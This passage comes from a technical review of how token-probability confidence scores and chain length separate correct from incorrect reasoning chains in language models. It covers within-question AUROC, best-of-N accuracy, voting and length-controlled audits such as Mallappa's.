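Separation within a question can be measured only on mixed questions, which have at least one correct and one incorrect chain. If the chains are all correct or all incorrect, every selection rule gets the same result. There may be few mixed questions. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 chains per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only 31 of 200 MATH500 questions and 96 of 300 GSM8K questions were mixed.

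If each chain is correct with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ chains include both kinds is

$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N.$$

A question's AUROC can be computed only if its sampled chains include both correct and incorrect ones. For a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, the chance of this is 19% with 4 chains and 56% with 16. Sampling more chains therefore brings more of the easy and very hard questions into the average, and two studies of the same model can get different AUROCs just because they sampled different numbers of chains.

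Post-training changes $p$ and therefore which questions are mixed. If within-question AUROC drops after training, the score may have become worse, or the data may only have lost the easier comparisons because the model now always gets those questions right. Researchers can distinguish these cases by restricting the comparison to questions that are mixed both before and after training, or by having both models score one fixed set of chains.

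### Uncertainty

Chains for the same question resemble one another, so 16 chains for each of 31 questions provide much less information than 496 independent observations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that a standard error for accuracy is wrong if it treats answers as independent when several belong to the same question or to questions that share a source. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

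Researchers usually compute a confidence interval for AUROC with a bootstrap over questions. They draw questions at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original data, keep all the chains for each drawn question, and recompute AUROC. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Pang and colleagues tested this idea on simulated blood tests of 100 pigs, with six samples from each. A pig corresponds to a question and a blood sample to a chain. When pigs differed substantially, resampling individual blood samples produced 95% intervals that contained the true AUROC only 55% to 82% of the time. Resampling whole pigs raised this to about 94%. They used a pooled AUROC. Many reasoning studies have far fewer than 100 mixed questions, and intervals based on 30 questions may be less reliable.

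More chains per question do not make up for a lack of questions. In an example by Miller, where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, even an unlimited number of answers to each question reduces the variance of measured accuracy by only two-thirds. Mallappa sampled 3,200 chains for MATH500, but the AUROC depended on only 31 questions. One way of smoothing token confidence beat another by 0.100 on MATH500, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.213. The interval is for the difference, which is the right quantity when two scores rank the same chains, because taking the difference within each resample removes much of the variation from questions that are hard for both scores.

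### Best-of-N accuracy and voting

*Best-of-N accuracy* is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring of N chains is correct. On the 16/64 question with N = 4, total and mean log-likelihood both fail because each scores a wrong chain highest.

Best-of-N accuracy depends only on which chain ranks first, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking. Suppose a question has five correct and five incorrect chains. If one incorrect chain ranks first and the other four rank last, the AUROC is 0.80 but selection fails. Swapping the correct and incorrect chains lowers the AUROC to 0.20, but selection succeeds. Iyengar proves that as N grows, the success rate on a question approaches the share of correct chains at the very top of the score range. Best-of-N accuracy can therefore fall as N increases if a usually reliable score occasionally gives an incorrect chain an extremely high value.

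Weighted voting instead sums the scores of all chains that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Zhou and colleagues describe a question with one correct chain that scores 2 and four incorrect chains that score 1 each and share the same wrong answer. The AUROC is 1 and best-of-5 selection would succeed, but the wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2. If the correct chain swapped scores with an incorrect one, the AUROC would fall to 0.38 and the wrong answer would still win, by 5 to 1. Voting accuracy is a poor measure of separation because it also depends on how often the model repeats the same mistake.

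A single draw of N chains gives a noisy estimate of best-of-N accuracy. *V-STaR* (2024) reduces the noise by sampling a larger pool of N chains and averaging over every possible set of $k$ of them. With the pool sorted from highest to lowest score, let $z_j$ be 1 if the chain in place $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} z_j\,\frac{\binom{N-j}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

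The formula assumes that no two chains have the same score. The chain in place $j$ is the top chain in a set of $k$ if the other $k-1$ come from the $N-j$ chains below it. The numerator counts those sets, and the denominator counts all sets of $k$ chains. For the four chains and $k=2$, the total ranks them D, B, A, C, which gives (3 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1)/6 = 0.50. The mean ranks them C, A, D, B, which gives (3 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/6 = 0.33.

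### Random and perfect choice

A best-of-2 accuracy of 0.50 may sound respectable, but choosing at random from the same four chains would also give 0.50. A perfect selector would reach 0.83, since only one of the six possible pairs, C and D, contains no right answer. Best-of-N accuracy needs both reference points. Random choice gives the average accuracy of a single chain, and perfect choice gives the share of questions with at least one correct chain. The share of the possible gain that a selector achieves is

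$$\frac{\text{selected}-\text{random}}{\text{perfect}-\text{random}}.$$

In Mallappa's data, a majority vote over 16 chains was almost equally accurate on both benchmarks, but the room for improvement differed greatly.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Majority vote | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (200 questions) | 78.6% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 96% |
| GSM8K (300 questions) | 86.2% | 91.0% | 98.0% | 41% |

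On MATH500, even a score that perfectly separated correct from incorrect answers could have beaten the majority vote on only one question out of 200. Finding no improvement there would therefore have provided almost no information about the score's quality.

The accuracy of a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever one exists, should be measured by counting the questions with at least one correct attempt, since estimating it from average accuracy can be very misleading. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

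Some studies use a stricter baseline than random choice. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares selectors with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token and writes one output. On its scale, greedy decoding is 0 and perfect choice is 1. Random choice among ten outputs scored −0.19, and Prometheus-2, a 7-billion-parameter judge model, scored −0.11. The judge chose better than chance, but a user would have done better with a single greedy output.

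### What to report

Researchers who report separation should state what their labels mean, how they obtained them, and whether the score is a total, a mean or something else. They should also report the number of questions, chains per question and mixed questions, the sampling settings, and how they treat unfinished chains. In Mallappa's MATH500 run, 17.7% of chains hit the length limit before giving an answer. Mallappa excludes them from the AUROC because a score could otherwise do well just by detecting truncated chains.

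When a score is used to choose among answers to one question, the main result should be the within-question AUROC, reported with its rules for ties and weights and a confidence interval from resampling questions. Pooled AUROC and the C-index are worth adding if the score will also be used to compare questions, and calibration error if users will read the score as a probability. Best-of-N accuracy should appear with N and the accuracies of random choice, perfect choice and majority vote. Mallappa also recommends reporting how well chain length alone ranks the same chains, since a confidence score can appear to separate correct from incorrect reasoning when it mostly favours shorter chains.

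## Scores computed from the model's own token probabilities

Log-likelihood uses only the probability of each token the model wrote in a chain. Newer scores, called confidence or certainty scores, also use the probabilities of tokens it could have written instead. They require no reward model or answer key, but they separate correct from incorrect reasoning only modestly. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the best of four such scores had a within-question AUROC of about 0.62, averaged over five recent models.

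### Scores from the written tokens

Total log-likelihood, mean log-likelihood and perplexity use only the probabilities of the written tokens. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) tested negative perplexity, which ranks chains in the same order as mean log-likelihood. They sampled 64 chains per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fairly hard MATH problems. Negative perplexity did not clearly separate correct chains from incorrect ones, and it tended to favour chains that never reached an answer. Many of those chains contain repeated text, which is easy to predict and so has a high mean log-likelihood.

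Purohit, Narayanam and Pal (2026), in *From Tokens to Steps*, score a reasoning step by the log-probability of its least probable token, because an average can hide one improbable token among many probable ones. They use the score to decide whether a large model should redo a step that a small model drafted. But the least probable token may have nothing to do with the reasoning. The step "But again, only some cases are covered", from the earlier example, could score no higher than −6.69 because of its first word.

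### Scores from the whole distribution

Let $p_1\ge p_2\ge\dots\ge p_V$ be the sorted probabilities of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary at one position. Each score below applies to a single position, and a chain's score is usually the average over its positions.

The simplest is the *maximum log-probability*, $\log p_1$. It equals the log-probability of the written token whenever the model writes its top candidate. *Negative entropy* takes all the candidates into account, weighting each by its probability:

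$$\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_j\log p_j.$$

The negative entropy of the model's next-token distribution is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the probability, and it falls as the probability spreads out. It equals the average log-probability of a token drawn at random from that distribution. Mean log-likelihood is therefore a noisy estimate of average negative entropy if the model samples from its distribution unchanged.

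Kang and colleagues proposed *self-certainty*, which measures how far the distribution is from one that gives every token the same probability:

$$-\frac1V\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log(V\,p_j).$$

The score is 0 for the uniform distribution and positive for any other. It is an average over the vocabulary in which every token has equal weight, however improbable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 20 most probable get 0.02% of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on how small the probabilities of the implausible tokens are.

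Many researchers use a cheaper version, *top-k self-certainty*, which averages over only the $k$ most probable tokens:

$$-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j.$$

This score usually rises as the distribution becomes more peaked, so despite the minus sign, a higher value usually means less uncertainty. If the top token takes most of the probability, little is left for the others, and their logarithms become large negative numbers. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give a score of (0.11 + 3.00)/2 = 1.55, while 0.50 and 0.45 give (0.69 + 0.80)/2 = 0.75.

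The rule has exceptions when much of the probability lies outside the top $k$. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.10 each give a top-2 self-certainty of 2.30, higher than the peaked distribution's. A larger $k$, such as 20, makes these exceptions less likely.

The *logit gap* is the difference between the log-probabilities of the top token and a lower-ranked one:

$$\log p_1-\log p_k.$$

*Logits* are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities. The table compares the scores on the two distributions, using only the top two candidates.

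| Score at one position | Probabilities 0.90 and 0.05 | Probabilities 0.50 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the written token | −0.11 or −3.00 | −0.69 or −0.80 |
| Maximum log-probability | −0.11 | −0.69 |
| Negative entropy | −0.24 | −0.71 |
| Top-2 self-certainty | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Logit gap | 2.89 | 0.11 |

Only the score in the first row depends on which token the model wrote. The other scores would be the same if it had written the less probable token, although that choice would affect the distributions at later positions.

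Top-k self-certainty equals the average logit gap between the top token and each of the $k$ candidates (counting the top token's gap to itself as 0), minus the top token's log-probability. In the peaked example, this is 2.89/2 + 0.11 = 1.55. The gaps are usually much larger than the log-probability term, so self-certainty and the logit gap tend to rank chains similarly.

### Access to the model

Users can't compute any of these scores from a service that returns only text. If the service also returns the log-probability of each generated token, they can compute total and mean log-likelihood, perplexity and minimum token probability. Maximum log-probability, top-k self-certainty and the logit gap also require the log-probabilities of the leading candidates at each position. Exact entropy and full self-certainty require the whole distribution, which means storing or processing tens of thousands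 of numbers per token.

Anyone can compute all of these scores for a model with open weights by running it once over the finished text, even if someone else wrote the reasoning chain. Some methods use more than the output probabilities. Purohit and colleagues, for example, also use the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token draws on earlier ones.

### DeepConf and the least confident stretch of a chain

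An average over a whole chain can hide a short stretch in which the model was very uncertain. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore introduced DeepConf, a family of methods that score parts of a chain. They start from top-k self-certainty at each token, $C_t$, and average it over a sliding window of $w$ tokens. The *lowest group confidence* is the smallest of these averages:

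$$\min_t\ \frac1w\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t}C_i,\qquad w=2048.$$

Suppose the window is two tokens long. A chain with token confidences 10, 10, 4, 4, 12, 12 has an overall average of 8.7 and a lowest window average of 4. A chain with a confidence of 8 at every token scores 8 on both measures, so it ranks below the first chain by overall average but above it by lowest window average.

Two other DeepConf scores are the mean of the lowest 10% of windows and the mean over the last 2,048 tokens, called *tail confidence*. An advantage of the lowest window is that software can compute it while the model is writing and stop a chain as soon as its confidence drops below a threshold. But Mallappa found that 44% of answered MATH500 chains and 75% of answered GSM8K chains were shorter than the 2,048-token window, and for those chains the score is just the average confidence.

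Fu and colleagues evaluated the scores mainly by voting accuracy with 512 chains per question. Weighting votes by average confidence barely changed accuracy. Discarding the 90% of chains with the lowest confidence had larger effects, which varied by model. On HMMT 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, filtering by tail confidence raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9%. The same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the model's overconfidence on problems it gets wrong. On AIME 2025, the filter raised GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 99.9%. They averaged each result over 64 random draws of chains, but that does not remove the uncertainty from having so few problems.

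### Separation within and across questions

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou and colleagues directly measured how well token-probability scores separate correct from incorrect reasoning. They sampled 512 chains per question from each of five open-weight models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Of the 660,480 chains, 641,173 had usable answers. They labeled chains by their answers and computed four scores from the 20 most probable tokens at each position. One of these scores, the logit gap, is the difference between the logits of the first and twentieth tokens.

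Each cell in the table gives the within-question AUROC, then the cross-question C-index, which measures how well a question's average score indicates the model's accuracy on it. All figures are averages over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Logit gap | Top-20 self-certainty | Negative entropy | Maximum log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 / 0.764 | 0.672 / 0.752 | 0.499 / 0.647 | 0.493 / 0.640 |
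| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 / 0.758 | 0.644 / 0.750 | 0.502 / 0.643 | 0.501 / 0.642 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 / 0.776 | 0.655 / 0.775 | 0.666 / 0.774 | 0.667 / 0.775 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 / 0.732 | 0.573 / 0.728 | 0.482 / 0.623 | 0.471 / 0.610 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 / 0.668 | 0.529 / 0.662 | 0.510 / 0.632 | 0.508 / 0.628 |
| Average | 0.615 / 0.740 | 0.615 / 0.733 | 0.532 / 0.664 | 0.528 / 0.659 |

For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores are close to chance at separating correct from incorrect reasoning within a question, although they give some indication of which questions are easy for the model. Negative entropy and maximum log-probability are also near chance for both Qwen models and slightly below it for Gemma 4-26B. Gemma 4-E4B is the only model for which the choice of score hardly matters.

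Zhou and colleagues did not test mean log-likelihood, but their results suggest it would do poorly on most of these models. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens more likely to be drawn, so the average log-probability of a drawn token lies between the negative entropy and the maximum log-probability. Those two scores have average within-question AUROCs of 0.532 and 0.528.

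The probabilities of lower-ranked tokens seem to contain information that the top token's probability lacks. In a separate set of chains, the logit gap between the first- and third-ranked tokens had an average within-question AUROC of 0.614. Replacing the third-ranked token with the eleventh raised this to 0.625, and going as far as the hundredth added almost nothing more. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC stayed near 0.50 for all of these gaps.

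The C-index was higher than the within-question AUROC in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and score, and in 34 of them the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Part of this difference comes from questions that are not mixed, which count only towards the C-index. When Zhou and colleagues kept only mixed questions, the average C-index for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and the interval for its difference from the AUROC just included zero. For Gemma 4-26B, the C-index was then lower than the AUROC, but the interval was very wide.

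The correct chain scored higher on the logit gap in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, compared with the 58% mentioned earlier for pairs from the same question. Both figures come from comparing individual chains, so they are the same statistic.

### Higher AUROCs in other studies

Some studies report AUROCs of 0.80 or more for similar scores. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) reached 0.807 in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles. For each chain they tracked three measures of uncertainty: entropy, a measure based on the probability of the chosen token, and an estimate of how well the training data support it. The last measure requires gradients, so it cannot be computed from output probabilities alone. They computed each measure for the next token and for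 the eventual answer, which gave six curves per chain. They summarized each curve by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A classifier trained on labelled chains then combined these 30 numbers.

The models wrote only one chain per question, always taking the most probable next token, so every comparison of a correct chain with an incorrect one involved two different questions. The 0.807 should therefore be compared with the 0.801 that Zhou and colleagues found for different-question pairs, and it provides no evidence about choosing among chains for one question. It is also the best of ten results. The same type of classifier scored from 0.727 to 0.807 on GSM8K and from 0.519 to 0.799 on ProntoQA.

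Grünefeld and colleagues also tested plain self-certainty, which needs no training on labelled chains. On GSM8K its AUROC ranged from 0.491 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.728 for Qwen3-0.6B. The classifier did far better on the Llama model (0.783) but no better on the Qwen model (0.727).

*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* reports an AUROC of 0.801 for self-certainty and 0.860 for the lowest 10% of windows, using Gemma-3-4B on MATH. It doesn't describe grouping chains by question, so these figures are most likely pooled. With 128-token windows, the windowed score had an AUROC of 0.874 for Gemma-3-4B but 0.744 for Qwen-2.5-3B.

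| Source | Score | Chains compared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Logit gap | Same question | 0.615 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Logit gap | Pooled | 0.799 |
| Grünefeld and colleagues | Trained classifier | Different questions | 0.519–0.807 |
| Grünefeld and colleagues | Self-certainty, GSM8K | Different questions | 0.491–0.728 |
| *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* | Self-certainty; lowest 10% of windows | Probably pooled | 0.801; 0.860 |

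The higher figures are therefore possible even if the scores only weakly separate correct from incorrect reasoning on the same question. The studies used different models and benchmarks, so the close agreement between some of their numbers is partly coincidence.

Pooled figures suit the method in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency* because it first decides, for each question, whether one chain is enough or the model should write more. On GSM8K with Gemma-3-27B, it accepted the first chain for 61% of the questions, and 98.6% of those answers were correct.

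### Effects of token type and position within a word

Certainty also depends on the kind of text the model is writing. Zhou and colleagues sorted tokens by their characters and found that word-like tokens had the lowest average certainty for every model, on every benchmark and with all four scores. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the logit gap was 14.6 for word-like tokens, 18.5 for punctuation and formatting, 19.6 for mathematical symbols and 23.1 for digits. A chain that contains more digits and fewer words can therefore have a higher average certainty even if its reasoning is no better.

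The gap also depends on a token's position within a word. In two-token words, it averaged 15.1 for the first token and 21.4 for the second, probably because the first token largely determines the rest of the word. After "hypot", for example, few continuations besides "enuse" are plausible.

Copying has a similar effect. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) examined 307 attempts by an AI agent to answer questions by searching documents. Tokens copied from the retrieved text had a mean log-probability 0.50 higher than other content tokens, which corresponds to a probability about 1.6 times as high. The difference was 0.61 in attempts that a judge marked correct and 0.38 in the others.

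Removing the easy tokens does little to help the scores separate correct from incorrect chains. Zhou and colleagues recomputed each average using only the first token of every multi-token word or number. The within-question AUROC improved in only 6 to 8 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, depending on the score, and the average gain was at most 0.003. Leaving out digits and a small group of unclassified tokens raised the average AUROC by at most 0.008. Giving the four main token types equal weight raised the AUROC for four of the five models, but GPT-OSS-20B, for example, only went from 0.531 to 0.550. Differences in token type affect a chain's score, but they do not explain most of the failure to separate the two groups.

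### Difficulty shows early and correctness late

Zhou and colleagues tested where in a chain the information lies by averaging the logit gap over only the first or last part of each chain.

| Tokens averaged | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question C-index |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Whole chain | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The first 1,000 tokens predict a question's difficulty almost as well as the whole chain, and even the first 300 give a C-index of 0.670. But the first 1,000 tokens don't help predict which chain will be correct. The beginning of a chain often restates the problem and sets up an approach, so a chain that ends in a mistake may not yet differ from one that succeeds.

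Tokens near the end of a chain carry more information about correctness. The last 100 tokens have an average within-question AUROC of 0.639, and the last 5% of each chain reaches 0.651, the highest of any window length tested. Late tokens have a larger advantage for the scores that did worst on whole chains. Using only the last 1,000 tokens raised the AUROC of negative entropy from 0.532 to 0.589 and that of maximum log-probability from 0.528 to 0.585. It also raised the AUROC of the logit gap for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.529 to 0.584, so the near-chance result for that model partly reflects averaging over the whole chain. Gemma 4-26B is an exception, dropping from 0.568 to 0.533.

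The tokens of the final answer alone gave an average AUROC of 0.633. Removing them from the last 1,000 tokens barely changed the AUROC (from 0.626 to 0.628), so the rest of the closing text, where the model sums up its solution, seems to contain much the same information.

Grünefeld and colleagues also reached an AUROC of 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens, which they take as a sign that errors can be detected early. But they compared chains for different questions, so the classifier may instead have detected which questions were hard for the model. GSM8K solutions can also be short, so 300 tokens may cover much of the chain.

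*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency* found the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.699 for the tail of the chain and 0.801 for the whole chain. If those figures are pooled across questions, they reflect question difficulty as well as correctness, so they do not directly contradict the within-question results. They do show that the end of a chain is not the best part to score for every purpose.

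### Voting with early and late certainty

Zhou and colleagues built a voting method on these findings, called *Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling*. It uses early certainty to decide how many chains to sample and late certainty to weight their votes:

1. The model writes chains until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has written 256. Each model has its own threshold, set on a separate group of competition problems.
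2. The software ranks all the chains with valid answers by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens. The least certain chain gets one vote, the next gets two, and so on.
3. The answer with the most votes wins.

Hard questions tend to produce fewer chains above the threshold, so they get more samples. Zhou and colleagues simulated the method by drawing repeatedly from stored chains. The method averaged 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 chains, and used 82.4% fewer tokens.

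| Method | Accuracy | Tokens relative to 256 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 32 chains | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Majority vote, 256 chains | 78.71% | 100% |
| Early certainty, then majority vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Early certainty, then votes weighted by late certainty | 79.54% | 17.6% |
| 256 chains, votes weighted by late certainty | 79.71% | 100% |

Most of the reduction in tokens would be possible without any certainty score. A majority vote over 32 chains uses even fewer tokens and is only 0.44 percentage points less accurate than one over 256. Using early certainty to choose the number of chains adds 0.17 points to the 32-chain result but uses about 40% more tokens. Weighting the votes produces a larger gain of 1.10 points. A fairer test of early certainty would apply the same weights to a fixed 32 chains. The gain from weighting varies by model, from 2.6 points for Gemma 4-E4B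 to none for Gemma 4-26B.

Certainty works much less well for picking a single chain. With 256 chains per question, taking the one with the highest self-certainty gave 73.85% accuracy, almost five points below the majority vote. Kang and colleagues found the same on MATH with 64 chains from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Taking the first chain with a usable answer gave 49.1%, picking the most certain chain gave 56.7%, a majority vote gave 63.4%, and weighting the votes by self-certainty rank gave 64.1%. Voting limits the effect of a single incorrect chain with an extreme score.

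## Chain length as a rival explanation

Incorrect chains tend to be longer than correct ones for the same question. A score that falls as a chain gets longer will therefore separate the two groups, even if it has little to do with the quality of the reasoning. In the running example, ranking the chains from shortest to longest gives the order B, D, A, C and an AUROC of 0.75 with answer labels, because D and A are the only misordered pair. On the same chains, total log-likelihood has an AUROC of 0.50 and mean log-likelihood 0.25. Counting tokens doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so a likelihood score helps in choosing chains only if it adds information beyond length.

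### How length enters a score

Total log-likelihood falls with every token, and dividing by the number of tokens removes that effect. Length has a different effect on scores based on the weakest part of a chain. DeepConf uses the lowest average confidence among a chain's 2,048-token stretches, and a longer chain contains more stretches, so it has more chances to include a low one. Similarly, the lowest of two rolls of a die averages 2.5, while the lowest of ten rolls of the same die averages 1.2.

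### Removing length from a score

Mallappa measures what a score adds to length with a *length-removed AUROC*, which takes three steps:

1. For each question, subtract the question's average from every chain's score, and do the same for the logarithm of every chain's length.
2. Fit a single slope, across all questions, that predicts the first quantity from the second.
3. Subtract the prediction from the score and compute the within-question AUROC of the remainder.

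The table applies this to total log-likelihood in the running example, where the slope is −3.73.

| Chain | Log length minus average | Total minus average | Predicted from length | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.13 | +0.45 | −0.48 | +0.93 |
| B | −0.57 | +1.45 | +2.11 | −0.66 |
| C | +0.82 | −3.55 | −3.06 | −0.49 |
| D | −0.38 | +1.65 | +1.43 | +0.22 |

Removing the effect of length leaves the AUROC at 0.50 with answer labels but raises it from 0.33 to 1.00 with chain labels, because A, the only sound chain, has a much higher total than expected for its 20 tokens. The four chains are invented, so they aren't evidence about real models, but they show that this adjustment can reveal a signal as well as erase one.

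### The token-confidence audit

In October 2026, Mallappa used this method to test DeepConf's score on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Mallappa computed the AUROC within each question, then averaged over the 31 mixed MATH500 problems and 96 mixed GSM8K problems, with 16 chains per problem.

| Score | MATH500 | MATH500, length removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, length removed |
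|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | – | 0.636 | – |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.486 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| Classifier trained on fluctuations | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.644 | 0.601 |

Chain length separated correct from incorrect reasoning better than DeepConf's score on MATH500, by 0.130 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.257), and about equally well on GSM8K. Once the effect of length was removed, DeepConf's score was at chance on both. Other ways of smoothing the confidence values did better on MATH500, but the best, at 0.684, still did worse than length.

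Mallappa looked at how confidence changes along a chain to find out why the score depends on length. Confidence drifts slowly, staying somewhat high or low for hundreds of tokens, and averaging over 2,048 tokens preserves much of that drift. If the confidence values of neighbouring tokens were unrelated, averaging would shrink their random variation by a factor of about 45, and the lowest average would hardly depend on the number of stretches.

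The next test used only chains of at least 6,144 tokens. It computed the score on the first 2,048 tokens of each chain and then on longer and longer beginnings, up to 6,144 tokens. Comparing a chain with itself rules out any difference between correct and incorrect chains. The score fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Mallappa then repeated the measurement on two kinds of altered copy:

- *Token shuffling* puts the same confidence values in random order, which destroys the slow drift. The fall shrank to 0.15.
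- *Phase randomizing* treats the sequence of values as a sum of waves, some slow and some fast. It keeps the strength of each wave but gives it a random starting point. The copy drifts as strongly as the original, but its dips no longer line up with anything in the text. The fall was 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, larger than in the real chains.

Slow drift and taking a minimum are therefore enough to make the score fall with length, even if the model does not become more confused as it goes on. The test does not show what causes the drift. If hard passages of reasoning cause some of it, the phase-randomized copies contain their effect too.

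This explanation also fits MATH500 better than GSM8K. Among correct MATH500 chains, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for DeepConf's score but only −0.08 for plain average confidence, so taking the minimum creates most of the dependence on length. On GSM8K, where most chains fit inside a single window, average confidence itself had a correlation of −0.50 with length, which taking the minimum cannot have caused.

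Confidence fluctuates more from token to token in incorrect chains, and this pattern partly survived the correction. The classifier in the table, which learned from labelled chains how much weight to give fast and slow fluctuations, still had an AUROC of 0.601 on GSM8K (interval 0.543 to 0.657). A simpler score that uses only the fastest fluctuations still had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks, but combining it with length did no better than length alone.

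The audit covers one small model and two sets of mathematics problems. With 31 mixed questions, the interval for DeepConf's AUROC on MATH500 with length removed runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest signal could have gone undetected. Fu and colleagues reported DeepConf's gains for much larger models on harder problems, where length may matter less.

### Length signals in other models

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026) found strong length signals in a wider range of models. Althoubi sampled eight chains per problem from Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 models, and from Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929. The average was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without, and the highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi classes as having no reasoning training.

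These AUROCs appear to be pooled. Althoubi reports no within-question figures and attributes the strong signal to the wide range of difficulty in competition mathematics. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on produced about 3,829 correct and 171 incorrect chains on MATH-500. Each incorrect chain has at most seven correct chains for the same question, so if the AUROCs are pooled, fewer than 0.2% of the correct-incorrect pairs come from the same question. An AUROC of 0.9 could then mostly reflect harder problems having longer solutions.

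The study disputes the claim in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) that reasoning training makes length a useful signal of confidence. That paper reports that the signal persists after adjusting for problem difficulty and GRPO's effect on length. Althoubi argues that the answer format explains the disagreement. Length reached 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, and the earlier paper's results fall within the multiple-choice range. The format may well matter, but pooled figures cannot show whether training changes the relation between length and correctness within a question.

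Length can also influence signals that seem to measure content. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", treating fewer as better. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807, but longer chains have room for more of these words. After a regression on length, using ranks instead of raw values, the AUROC fell to 0.474. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.611, so whether the count carries any signal beyond length depends on the correction used.

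Tests on larger models provide some opposing evidence. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 24 to 31 billion parameters on mathematics, science and factual questions. They sorted the outputs into ten bins by length, computed the AUROC inside each bin and averaged the results.

| Score | AUROC, all lengths | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length, shortest first | 0.686 | 0.524 |
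| DeepConf | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Self-certainty | 0.669 | 0.625 |

DeepConf's score lost almost no predictive power after controlling for length, in sharp contrast to the audit's result. But Braun and colleagues sampled one response per question in each run, so every comparison involved two different questions. A model can be more confident on the easier question even when its two answers have the same length. Their result shows that confidence contains information about question difficulty beyond length. The audit found no such additional information for choosing among chains that answer the same question. These findings are compatible, but neither study reports an AUROC for a large model that compares answers to the same question and controls for length.

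### Differences between models

The relation between chain length and accuracy may vary by model. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) drew three chains for each of 150 MATH-500 problems, sorted each model's chains by length and divided them into ten equal groups.

| Model | Accuracy in the best tenth | Accuracy in the longest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 44.4% |
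| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100.0% | 84.4% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that a long chain usually means the model is struggling in the case of the two DeepSeek models, but mostly reflects style in the other two, which write long chains whatever the problem. If they are right, the audit used a model from the family in which length is most informative.

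The difference may be smaller than it looks. These tenths mix easy and hard problems. The stated limit was 8,192 tokens per chain. The longest chains from the DeepSeek models averaged over 4,500 words, so many may have hit the limit and stopped without an answer. Qwen3's longest chains averaged 8,898 words, more than the limit should allow, so it may not have applied equally to every model. Qwen3's accuracy also varied across the tenths, dropping to 68.9% in the second-longest.

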